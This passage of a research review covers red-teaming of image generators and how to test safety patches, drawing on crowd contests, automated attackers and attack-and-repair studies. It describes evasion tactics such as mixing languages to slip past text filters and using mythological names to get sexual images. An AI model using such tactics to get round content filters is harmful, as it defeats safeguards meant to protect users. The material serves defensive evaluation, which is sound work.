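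The organisers ran the second round in sub-Saharan Africa from October 2023 to January 2024, with local events and online sessions. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that 83 of the 111 participants came from the region and that the round added about 3,000 examples. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts used African languages, but many others mentioned local ethnic groups or used local slang.

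In a larger project that followed, reported in *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, using an interface modelled on Nibbler's. Students submitted 26,139 pairs with about 20,500 different prompts. Only 83 of those prompts also appeared in the Nibbler data used for comparison.

Two people rarely type the same sentence, so that small overlap is weak evidence by itself, and a map of the prompts by meaning is better. The two collections shared common themes such as violence and nudity, but PLACES also had clusters from a single region, including some specific to Ghana, Nigeria or Karnataka in India. Much of the Nibbler data also fell outside the range of PLACES, but most of that portion came from one participant.

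In Nibbler, 74% of prompts contained a term tied to a particular culture, compared with 58% in PLACES. Nibbler's references leaned heavily towards art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals, social life and the law.

Some students mixed English with a local language in their prompts. Rastogi and colleagues ran two text filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on these prompts and on their English translations. Of the prompts each filter flagged in translation, ShieldGemma passed about 39% in the original mixture and Perspective API passed about 25%.

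The researchers conclude that mixing languages can get prompts past filters. It got some prompts past Perspective API, but nearly as many others passed only in English. The API flagged 20.9% of the prompts in English and 20.6% in the original mixture, so mixing languages changed which prompts it caught much more than how many. An attacker could still benefit by trying both versions and keeping the one that passes.

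The most distinctive results from PLACES are new kinds of harm. In Nigeria, some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Participants in India objected to pictures that misused the national flag or showed a child greeting an elder in the wrong way. Others complained that a generator had drawn burgers when they asked for a local dish, or had confused two Hindu festivals.

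A developer could include all of these requests in a fixed prompt set and still record no failures, because the judge would have no rule against the resulting pictures. A patch for nudity or gore won't help. The festival mistake needs better training data, because filtering can't correct how a generator depicts Diwali.

It is much less clear whether a company should forbid all the other pictures. A film-maker or novelist may have good reasons to show somebody breaking a religious rule, and a generator that refused every picture offensive under some religious custom would refuse a great many. PLACES is a good way to discover such objections, but the company still has to decide which to turn into rules.

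### The raters often disagreed with the participants

The professional raters agreed with Nibbler's participants far more about sexual content than about stereotypes. The table shows how many submissions each group put in each category.

| Type of harm | Participants | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
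| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Participants reported stereotypes in 407 submissions, but a majority of raters saw them in only three. Either the participants submitted many weak examples, perhaps to gain points, or the raters missed harms that people with different backgrounds could see. Quaye and colleagues favour the second explanation and admit that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Parrish, Kirk and colleagues had anticipated this problem in their 2023 proposal for the contest, also titled *Adversarial Nibbler*, and decided to publish all five ratings instead of settling each case by majority vote.

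*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. For its dataset, DIVE, 637 people judged 1,000 of Nibbler's pairs, with 20 to 30 people judging each one. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. They flagged many cases of bias that the professionals and two automatic classifiers had missed. All three had passed 307 of the 450 pairs in the bias category.

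The DIVE raters disagreed within groups as well as between them. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 out of 1, and the differences between groups were fairly small. For instance, a woman would give a higher harm score than a man about 55% of the time. In simulations, five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that panels of everyone else would pass. That is around 6% of the category, which matters for a company with users all over the world but is far too little to explain the drop from 407 to 3.

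DIVE also exaggerates the disagreement in two ways. Rastogi and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier raters had been split. They also asked each person how harmful the picture was to them and how harmful others would find it, then used the higher score when comparing people with the classifiers. So both explanations for Nibbler's missing stereotypes are likely to be partly true.

This makes a patch for stereotypes hard to evaluate. If a developer's own raters barely recognise the failures the crowd reported, the measured attack success rate will be close to zero both before and after the patch.

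### Nobody used the rounds to test a patch

Because Nibbler ran in rounds, a developer could have patched a generator using the first round's prompts and then tested it on the second round's, to see whether the fix stopped attacks that people found later. Quaye and colleagues report no such experiment. They also don't give results for each generator, partly because they didn't want to publicize weaknesses.

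The later rounds don't show whether fixes worked either. Aroyo and Smith-Loud write that the second round helped to "identify and mitigate" harms linked to African terms, but they give no measurements from before and after any change.

The *Adversarial Nibbler Dataset* includes the time of each attempt, the name of the generator and a code for the participant, so a researcher could check whether DALL-E 2 failed less often in later rounds. But the dataset's description lists no record of patches, and Quaye and colleagues warn that companies could change their models, filters and prompt rewriting during the contest. The participants and themes also changed between rounds. A fall in violent pictures might mean that OpenAI had fixed something, or that the new participants were more interested in stereotypes.

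Stable Diffusion would be a better choice because anyone can keep a fixed copy of its weights. A researcher could still patch it with the first round's prompts, using one of the defences described earlier, and test it on the second round's. Because the participants changed from mostly North American to mostly African, this would be a fairly demanding test of whether the patch generalises.

### Can a program replace the crowd?

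Collecting prompts from people is slow, so Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, tried to generate more from those the contest had already collected. They took 1,000 of Nibbler's prompts, 250 for each of four types of harm, and identified seven strategies in the participants' annotations. Four language models then rewrote every prompt using each strategy, and software kept the four least similar versions. This produced 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours of computing.

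The table compares this method, called Seed2Harvest, with the original human prompts and with two simpler uses of the same language models. The middle columns give the share of pictures that each of three automatic detectors flagged.

| Source of prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's filter | Q16 | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Models given a human prompt | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
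| Models given a strategy | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
| Models given both (Seed2Harvest) | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

Seed2Harvest's success rate is lower than that of the human prompts on two detectors and more than twice as high on the third, so Quaye and colleagues are being generous when they call the rates comparable. The comparison is also unequal, because the human prompts were scored on pictures that participants had picked out as harmful, while Seed2Harvest was scored on everything the generators drew. The human prompts should therefore have scored far higher than 41%, and their low scores suggest that the detectors missed many harmful pictures or didn't cover the right harms.

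NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged 31.2% of the pictures from hate prompts, close to the 35.6% it flagged from sexual prompts. Stable Diffusion's filter, which looks for sexual content, flagged slightly more pictures from the bias prompts than from the sexual ones. These figures make it hard to tell whether the new prompts work better or worse than the old ones.

The wider geographic spread is more convincing. Seed2Harvest's prompts named 535 places, compared with 58 in the human set. Much of that difference comes from having nearly 28 times as many prompts. But the set made from strategies alone, with only 1,050 prompts, named 130 places, more than twice as many as a human set of about the same size.

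A language model can replace Accra with Helsinki in a thousand prompts, which helps check whether a patch holds in different settings. But swapping place names doesn't require local knowledge of the kind the students in PLACES had, who knew which pictures would upset their neighbours. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that some machine-written prompts may rely on stereotypes, and that gaps in the original human prompts can carry over.

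Seed2Harvest also starts with seven strategies that people had already used and looks for new ways to apply them. It is therefore good for testing whether a patch stops reworded attacks, but poor for finding new strategies. It tested only old generators (DALL-E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion), so its success rates may be very different on current products.

In *ART*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to look at a picture and suggest changes to the prompt, and another to rewrite the prompt accordingly. The two models repeat this for 50 rounds, starting from a request for a picture of a cat. The attack is adaptive because each suggestion depends on the generator's last picture. However, the generators in the main tests had no safety filters to get past.

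ART succeeded with 56.3% of its prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.9% on version 2.1 and 63.3% on SDXL. Those rates are high partly because a prompt counted as a success if any of six detectors flagged any of five pictures. Under this rule, even ordinary photo captions succeeded 6.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though ART's prompts succeeded at about nine times that rate.

Wu and colleagues gave the three generators the same prompts and found that SDXL produced the fewest unsafe pictures. ART later found SDXL the easiest of the three to attack. The two teams used different judges and different sets of harms, so these results don't prove that SDXL was better at resisting old prompts and worse at resisting new ones. But a fixed set can't reveal this kind of reversal, because nobody rewrites its prompts to suit the generator.

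ART also found indirect approaches. For sexual pictures, it tended to use the names of figures from Greek myth and the Bible, with no explicit words. It may have learned this from people, since its training data came from Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and pictures. People might still judge some of ART's prompts unsafe. Li and colleagues called a prompt safe if four text detectors passed it, but Nibbler's text classifiers had passed most of the prompts that human raters judged unsafe.

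Li and colleagues argue that automation is cheaper and less biased than a crowd, but they didn't test ART against Nibbler's participants. A fair comparison would need the same generators, judges and number of attempts for both. They also admit that their detectors reflect the views of the people who labelled the training data. In one case, those people were mostly in North America.

Automation produces more prompts and can adapt them to each generator. White Circle's RISE also searches for new strategies on its own, and it succeeded against current commercial products. The case for using a crowd to find nudity or gore is now fairly weak. It is stronger for harms that depend on local knowledge, because a program can search only for pictures that its judge classifies as harmful.

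### The costs of using people

A crowd's time is cheap. The universities in PLACES received an average of $120 to $150 for each participant and supervisor. For the 524 known submitters, that comes to roughly $2.40 to $3 per submitted pair, not counting supervisors, workshops and the researchers' time.

Checking harmful examples can take longer than finding them. Five raters judged each of Nibbler's 1,518 pairs, and each rater spent just over five minutes per pair, for a total of more than 630 hours of skilled work. A program could produce a larger dataset in an afternoon. The organisers could have avoided this work by asking participants to check one another's submissions, as Dynabench contests normally do, but they thought it would be unethical to make people look at other people's harmful pictures.

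Looking at the pictures is a burden on testers. In Punjab, PLACES paid for a mental health counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service. Some may have gone for other reasons, but that is a lot of demand from people who had been warned and could drop out at any time. Nibbler's volunteers got links to advice and encouragement to take breaks. Using a program to search for gore avoids this burden, which is probably the best argument for automating as much of the work as possible.

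The law can also rule out testing by a crowd. Where it is illegal to create or possess a certain kind of picture, a successful test breaks the law unless testers are exempt. A company might be able to arrange legal cover for a small team of its own staff, but this would be much harder for hundreds of anonymous volunteers in different countries, each of whom might see 12 pictures from a single prompt. For illegal material, a developer may have to test only whether the prompt filter refuses the request, without generating any pictures. This would leave the later safeguards untested on some of the worst pictures a generator could make.

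## Do repeated rounds of attack and repair build lasting protection?

A developer can repair a generator repeatedly by retraining it on the attacks that worked, inviting people to attack the new version, and retraining it again on whatever they find. In the penguin example, testers might first succeed by describing a stout seabird. Once the retrained filter stops those descriptions, they have to try something else, perhaps the Antarctic beach, and the next repair covers that too. If the number of strategies is limited, attackers should eventually run out of new ones.

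The clearest controlled experiments on repeated attack and repair used models that read or write text. Adversarial Nibbler tested image generators in rounds, but its organisers reported no repairs between rounds. The text results apply to image generators only to the extent that the two problems are similar.

### How the cycle works

The method is older than Dynabench, the website that hosted Nibbler's first round, but Dynabench turned it into a standard procedure. In the procedure that *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes, a participant writes an example meant to fool a current model, sees the model's answer immediately and can try again. Other people check whether the model was wrong. Researchers then use the confirmed examples to test existing models and train a stronger one, which becomes the target in the next round.

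The number of rounds matters because some strategies are hard to find. If a crowd has a 10% chance of finding a certain strategy in each round, and the developer always repairs what the crowd finds, the chance that the strategy is still unrepaired after n rounds is 0.9^n, which is 73% after three rounds and 12% after twenty. If the chance of finding it is 1% per round, the chance that it is still unrepaired after twenty rounds is 82%.

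Old weaknesses can also return. Kiela and colleagues warn that participants may focus so heavily on the current model's faults that later models lose the gains from earlier rounds. They recommend testing each new model on the examples from every previous round.

### Attackers did worse until they could use a conversation

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three rounds of attack and repair on a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe. They first trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid online workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each. After collecting 1,000 messages that got past the classifier, the team retrained it on all the attacks so far and started the next round. From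 the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

The share of attackers' messages that got through fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then to 18.3%, and the attackers' average score fell from 4.56 points to 1.6. Having to beat two classifiers made almost no difference, because fewer than 1% of messages got past the newer one but not the original. So the gain appeared in the next round, against people who wrote new attacks and could see which ones failed.

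The workers had to be inventive from the first round. None of the 100 attack messages sampled from that round contained profanity, compared with 13 of 100 messages written when the researchers simply asked for offensive ones. The attacks also used more negation (23 messages to 12) and more figures of speech (19 to 11).

Dinan and colleagues then let the workers reply within a conversation. An encouraging sentence can be harmless by itself but cruel as a reply to somebody who asks whether to hurt themselves. The classifier had learnt to judge single messages, and the workers' average score rose to 2.89. The setback may have been larger, because the paper also reports that 76.8% of the messages got through. With two tries per point, that should give an average of about 4.7, which is inconsistent with 2.89.

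Retraining the classifier on these attacks helped, but it helped more when the classifier could also read the conversation. The repair therefore needed both new examples and a change to the classifier's input.

For comparison, the team trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages from people who weren't trying to fool a model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

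| Test messages | Original classifier | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

(The zero is there by design, since all of those attacks had beaten the original classifier.)

Training on attacks made the classifier much better at catching other attacks from the same rounds. It also improved performance on ordinary offensive messages, though less than training on ordinary messages did. On Wikipedia comments, the classifier got worse, mainly because it flagged too many harmless comments. It caught 86.1% of offensive comments, up from 81.5%, but only 71.4% of its flags were correct, down from 85.3%. Those figures imply about two and a half times as many false alarms and 6% more offensive comments caught. A company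 that tracked only the attackers' falling scores would not see the extra false alarms.

Part of the reason may be that the safe training examples came from friendly small talk, which gave the classifier little practice on harmless messages that resemble attacks. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) handled this better in four rounds on hate speech. Trained annotators wrote about 40,000 entries, including some 15,000 challenging variations. Many of these variations changed a text as little as possible while turning it from hateful to harmless or the reverse. Latent Guard needed similar harmless counterparts.

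The later models were harder to trick and also did better on HateCheck, a separate set of tests, so the gain extended beyond the annotators' own attacks. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck. However, the matched pairs may have contributed as much to this gain as the repeated rounds, because the annotators introduced the pairs in the second round.

### Does training on attacks help with ordinary questions?

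A fair comparison has to separate the effect of attacking a model from differences between the people who do it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, did this by randomly assigning paid workers to three groups. All wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages from the same pool. Two groups each faced a different model and earned a bonus for every question that fooled it, while the third group had no model to fool.

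The team then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The results below are the share of test questions that one of these models, RoBERTa, answered exactly after training on about 11,300 questions. The attackers had been trying to fool a different model, BERT.

| Training questions | Other researchers' attacks on RoBERTa | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | NewsQA (news articles) |
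|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 21.9% | 60.0% | 33.8% |
| Random sample of all attempted attacks | 21.3% | 65.4% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8% | 66.4% | 44.0% |

Training on attacks usually improved results on a different team's attacks but worsened them on ordinary questions. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on attacks on nine of twelve outside collections. Training on attacks often helped on DROP, one of the twelve, but its creators had also written it to be adversarial. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, so they could not measure the attackers' success in a later round.

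Their data suggest why the attacks made poor training material. In one pair of equal-sized samples, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful attacks. The model was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about something else. Training data made up of those attacks therefore mostly covers the earlier model's weaknesses.

The middle row of the table shows that training on all the attempted attacks gave nearly the same protection against other attacks as training on only the successful ones, and did less damage elsewhere. Developers who discard failed attacks are probably losing useful training data, since the filter should keep catching the harmful prompts it already catches.

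### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one to three rounds were too few, so they ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), using only ten passages of text to keep the cost down. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or didn't, and a model had to tell which. One group tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round, a second tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third wrote statements without a model. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and about 7,000 of each group's statements passed checking.

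The main test used nearly 1,000 new statements about the same passages. Eight researchers wrote them without trying to fool a model. Three of the researchers were on the team and wrote about two thirds of the statements, so the test wasn't entirely independent.

For the first four rounds, ordinary statements were the best training data. By the twentieth, the order had reversed. The model trained on attacks against a changing target got 84.4% right, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, and it also beat the one trained on attacks against an unchanging target. When the team trained a newer model on the same data, the attacks still helped, but they reduced errors by only about 16%.

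The advantage disappeared on two outside collections of statements, where all three models did about as well as the model the team started from.

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on attacks made models worse on ordinary data, but Wallace and colleagues found that it made them better. The number of rounds probably explains part of the conflict. Attacks were also the worse training data in Wallace's first four rounds, which is consistent with Kaushik's result after one round. Attackers who face a changing model have to keep finding new things to write about, and in Wallace's study the statements written against a changing model used more varied vocabulary and resembled one another less.

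But the tests differed too. Wallace's ordinary test used the same ten passages as training, with about 700 training statements for each. Kaushik's ordinary tests came from other collections, some of them containing quite different kinds of text. Outside the ten passages, twenty rounds of attacks neither helped nor harmed Wallace's models. Many rounds therefore seem to work well for the material that the attackers cover, but there is little evidence that they protect beyond it. Neither team varied both the number of rounds and the distance of the test from the training data, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

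This would mean that twenty rounds of attempts to make an image generator produce nudity might protect it very well against nudity but hardly at all against pictures of self-injury.

### Repairs from a single example

Companies often need to act after seeing one or two successful attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether so few examples are enough to protect a chatbot. They took one example of each of six published attack strategies and had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations of each, spread over different harmful requests. They then retrained the chatbot's prompt filter on the imitations and some harmless prompts.

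This cut the success rate of new attacks in familiar forms by a factor of more than 240. The team also tested the filter on an unseen variant of each strategy, such as requests written in a different code from the one used in training. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15.

Most of these variants are reworded attacks. Some combine two tricks, but in at least one case the filter's training had already included the second trick as part of another of the six strategies. No test used a strategy entirely absent from training, so the large reductions are not evidence that the filter protects against new strategies.

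Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the full number of imitations was used. A simpler defence based on character patterns also did well on familiar attacks, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants. Word lists for image prompts had the same weakness.

Retraining the filter made it refuse only slightly more harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts used for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after software had removed inappropriate content. So the filter might refuse more of the borderline requests that a doctor or novelist would make.

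Peng and colleagues measured only one repair, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how it works may find new ways around it. The company also has to notice the first attack before it can make a repair, so the approach suits harms that build up over many uses better than those where a single success is a disaster.

### Letting programs attack and defend

A round took Wallace's workers about a day. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 make hundreds of rounds practical by replacing the workers with programs, as AdvUnlearn did for concept erasure. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) groups some of these projects under "attack-defense co-evolution", in which both sides keep adapting to each other.

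Newer designs address some of the weaknesses in the earlier experiments. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) describes a system that archives all its successful attacks and retrains the defending model on the whole archive together with harmless data. This should make the model less likely to lose its resistance to old attacks. *CoER* (2026) pursues the same goal by training the defender against past attackers as well as current ones. It deals with instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, and reports better resistance on outside benchmarks as well as its own tests.

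Some of the projects retrain the model itself, which can make it less useful. *DARWIN* (2026) criticizes two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, for this and instead trains a separate filter, which can also protect other language models. The training includes harmless prompts, which are meant to teach the filter to judge a prompt by its purpose rather than by superficial signs of an attack.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) goes further on both false alarms and testing. It trains a group of attacking programs against a group of filters, and includes harmless requests that look borderline so that filters are penalized for blocking too much. The final test uses attacks from outside the training loop. This is a stricter measure than a fall in the attackers' success rate, which may only mean that the attacking programs have stopped producing new kinds of attack. But the attackers in the loop use six families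 of tactics, such as role-play and translation, and the outside attacks may well come from the same families. More rounds of training could keep producing variations on those six without adding a new family.

### From text to pictures

The text experiments apply most directly to an image generator's prompt filter, which is also a model that processes text. People can word an insult or an image request in countless ways. They also adapt in similar ways. Dinan's workers used negation heavily, as did some of Nibbler's participants. A company that ran several rounds on its prompt filter could reasonably expect attackers to succeed less often each time, but it should also expect more false alarms unless it trained the filter on difficult harmless prompts too.

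In photo editing, as in the conversation experiment, harm can depend on context. A filter that has been through many rounds of attack and repair with typed prompts might therefore do badly once the company lets users upload photos, unless it can examine the instruction and the photo together.

Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise a harmful answer only after sending it, partly because users read a chatbot's text as the model produces it. A company that runs an image generator has an advantage here, because it can check the finished picture before showing it to the user. If this check blocks a picture whose prompt passed the filter, the company has found a new attack that it can use in the next round of training.

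The cycle would then repeat the picture check's errors. A company that relied on NudeNet, which missed most of the explicit nudity on DALL·E 3, would record most of the successful attacks as harmless prompts and might then train its filter to allow them. Kiela and colleagues raise a related problem. Generative models have no single right answer to compare an output against, so people may have to judge whether each output is acceptable. Nibbler's raters often disagreed with its participants about that.

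The cycle of attack and repair is least suited to implicitly adversarial prompts. In Dinan's experiment, the harm was in the message, so people could label it offensive without knowing anything about the classifier. Whether the beach prompt leads to harm, however, depends on what the generator draws. An image experiment therefore needs separate labels for the prompt and the picture, as in Nibbler and *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026).

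Retraining the prompt filter on the beach prompt would teach it to refuse an ordinary request. The filter might keep refusing even after a later repair stopped the image model from adding penguins, because the old label would still be in the training data. Such prompts are more useful for repairing the image model or the picture check. If one beach picture in twenty contains a penguin, blocking the prompt also blocks 19 acceptable pictures for every forbidden one, while an accurate picture check blocks only the one with the penguin.

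## How should a fix be tested, and what is a fixed benchmark still good for?

A sound test of a patch runs both the old and patched versions of the generator on several sets of attacks that differ in how new they are to the developer. Developers will naturally rerun the prompts that led to the patch, but this isn't enough, even if every prompt fails. Some would have failed on the old version too, and rerunning them doesn't test how the patched version responds to other prompts.

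### Run the old version again

As a control, the developer should first rerun the known prompts on the unpatched generator, with the same judge and the same number of pictures per prompt as for the patched one.

The known prompts are a biased sample because each was listed only after it had worked at least once. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts, each of which produces a forbidden picture one time in ten, and save the roughly 100 that succeed. If they rerun those 100 on the same generator, only about ten will succeed, so a developer who tests a fix without a control would see a 90% improvement even if the fix did nothing.

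The 400 previously flagged prompts that Wu and colleagues included in their comparison of Stable Diffusion versions show the effect. Even if those 400 had produced every picture that the study's checker flagged on version 1.5, their success rate would have been at most 70%. (Part of the gap could come from differences between the original filter or generator and the ones in the study.)

In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that fixing the seed, the number that sets a generator's starting noise, often fails to remove chance from the output. They tested six generators on three types of graphics processor. Repeating a run exactly always gave identical pictures, but most generators produced a different picture when they processed the same prompt and seed in a batch with other requests. The change was slight for SDXL, but for Janus-Pro-7B, average similarity to the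 original picture was as low as 0.23, where 1 means identical.

An outside tester can't choose which customers' requests share a batch, so comparing single pictures before and after a patch is unreliable. Making many pictures per prompt and comparing the rates of forbidden ones works better. A developer can also keep the hardware and batches the same, and Conde and colleagues recommend that safety audits report both. Their prompts were harmless subjects such as brick walls and scoreboards, so the study doesn't show how often a change of batch turns an acceptable picture into a forbidden one.

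Patches that retrain the model add another source of randomness. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained the same generator five times on data without unsafe pictures, changing only the training seed, and measured each copy's unsafe rate five times. Differences between the copies accounted for 55% of the variation in the unsafe rate, but only 6% when 1.21% of the training data was unsafe. A company needs to test only the copy it will release, but a researcher who claims that a training method works should repeat the training.

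### An invented example

The developer next runs both versions on reworded attacks and on strategies kept out of the patch. The figures below are invented examples of the attack success rates the developer might find.

| Attacks | Old version | Patched version | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known prompts | 60% | 2% | 97% |
| Reworded attacks | 58% | 15% | 74% |
| Held-out strategies | 55% | 40% | 27% |

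The relative reduction is the fall divided by the old rate, so for known prompts it is (60 − 2) / 60, or 97%.

A developer who announced only that the patch had cut successful attacks by 97% would be right about the known prompts. But customers wouldn't learn that attackers who use a different strategy still succeed 40% of the time, 20 times as often as those who reuse a known prompt. Customers might also assume that the patch had trained the generator to avoid penguins, when it had mostly trained a filter to recognise one way of describing them.

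The control affects the last row most. Suppose every held-out prompt had worked when testers collected it. Without rerunning the old version, the developer would compare 40% with 100% and claim a 60% reduction, more than double the true figure.

Sample size matters too. With 100 independent attempts on each version, the fall from 55% to 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts on each, the interval narrows to about 11 to 19 points. But if all 1,000 attempts use the same four strategies, the developer has a more precise estimate for those four and still knows little about any others.

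The developer should also report each strategy's success rate separately. If two of the four strategies succeed 80% of the time and the others never do, an attacker will soon settle on one of the two that work.

### Keep whole strategies out of the patch

The usual way to get a held-out test is to set aside a random fifth of the collected prompts. This works badly when many of them are near-duplicates. If the penguin developer has 1,000 adversarial prompts, with 100 rewordings of each of ten strategies, a random split leaves about 80 examples of every strategy for training the filter, so the test contains no new strategies.

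If the filter catches 95% of attacks that use a familiar strategy and 30% of those that use a new one, the random split will give a score of about 95%. Training on eight strategies and testing on the other two will give about 30%. Both scores are accurate, but only the second measures how well the filter catches new strategies.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured a similar effect with filters for language models. He gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and scored the filters by how often they ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. With random splits, one filter ranked 99.6% of pairs correctly. When he held out each dataset in turn for testing, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means about 22 times as many pairs were in the wrong order.

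The filters had partly learnt to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so for those, recognising the dataset was enough to classify a prompt correctly. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap. SafeGuider's classifier, which used plain photo captions, may have taken a similar shortcut.

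Two datasets can contain the same attack strategy, so leaving one out of training may not leave out the strategy. The developer should therefore sort the prompts by strategy first, then remove every example of a held-out strategy from all the training sources. Removing duplicates is also sensible. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of filters for language models, removed duplicates within and between datasets and kept nine datasets out of training. But only 376 of the 10,703 prompts in its held-out test were malicious, which leaves few attacks for judging any one strategy.

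People can disagree about where one strategy ends and another begins, as Nibbler's participants and raters did. Someone who isn't working on the patch should therefore sort the prompts by strategy before the work starts. Otherwise the patch's makers could see the results and then reclassify an attack they missed as a different strategy.

A held-out set also becomes less useful once the developer acts on its results. If the developer sees the 40% and improves the patch in response, the next test needs different strategies, because the original ones have influenced the patch.

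### Let people attack the patched version

Stored prompts don't change after a refusal, so the test also needs people or programs that can query the patched generator and adjust their attacks. It is best to assign testers at random to the old or the new version without telling them which they have. People who attacked the old version first would use what they had learnt on the new one, which would make the patch look less effective than it is.

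Both groups need the same access and number of attempts, and the developer should count failures as well as successes. In a stricter test, the developer would also tell the testers how the patch works, since real attackers may find out.

An attack can seem skilful when it succeeds only because it was tried many times. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of language models and submitted each one unchanged 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Testers of an image generator could check for this by having one group repeat the plain request for a penguin as many times as the other groups try other prompts. If that group does just as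 well, the patched generator probably fails because it is inconsistent rather than because the attacks are clever.

### Check harmless requests at the same time

The developer should also send both versions the same harmless requests to see how many the patch newly blocks or spoils. A random sample of real requests would show the effect on ordinary users. The developer also needs harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as those in *OVERT*, and some that are close to what the patch targets, such as the Penguin paperback request.

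Testers need to check that the requests in the harmless set are harmless. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, took supposedly ordinary prompts from WildChat. A manual check of the 1,200 prompts that had led to toxic answers found 54 attacks that earlier labelling had missed. If such prompts stay in the harmless set, a filter that correctly blocks them appears to be over-refusing.

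Picture quality needs checking on sensitive prompts as well as ordinary ones. *ASCG* (2026), a paper about a concept-suppression method, warns that a patched model can produce good pictures on harmless benchmarks but unrecognisable ones when a prompt involves nudity. A detector may score those pictures as safe because it finds nothing in them. A company might not mind if this happens to somebody who asks for pornography, but it could also happen to an art student who asks for a classical sculpture.

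### What no successful attacks can prove

Suppose the patched generator survives 300 attempts without producing one forbidden picture. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)^300.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

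Even with a 1% limit, a group that makes 10,000 attempts could get 100 forbidden pictures. The limit also holds only for prompts drawn from the same source as the 300. If all 300 described a stout seabird, the result puts no limit on the success rate of prompts about Antarctic beaches.

The attempts must also be independent. A developer might generate 30 pictures from each of ten prompts. If each prompt either always works or never does, those 300 pictures amount to only ten attempts, and the upper limit for the share of prompts that work is about 26%.

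A poor judge weakens the result further. NudeNet detected only 8% of explicit nudity on DALL·E 3. With that detection rate, finding no nudity in 300 pictures would be compatible with a true nudity rate of about 12%.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen strategy

Confidence limits of this kind don't cover attack strategies outside the sample. The Good–Turing estimate uses how often each known strategy has turned up to estimate what the sample missed. Ecologists have used the same idea to estimate how many species they have yet to see, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing. For image generators, a "species" would be an attack strategy.

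Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, gives Good's formula, which in this case is

chance that the next submission uses an unseen strategy ≈ number of strategies seen exactly once / number of submissions.

The reasoning is that testers nearly missed the strategies they saw only once. If there are many of these, testers probably missed others entirely.

Suppose a crowd sends the penguin developer 500 submissions. Of these, 450 describe the bird, 45 use a few other strategies that each appear several times, and five use strategies that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next submission uses a new strategy is 5 / 500, or 1%, so the developer should expect to read about 100 more submissions before finding one.

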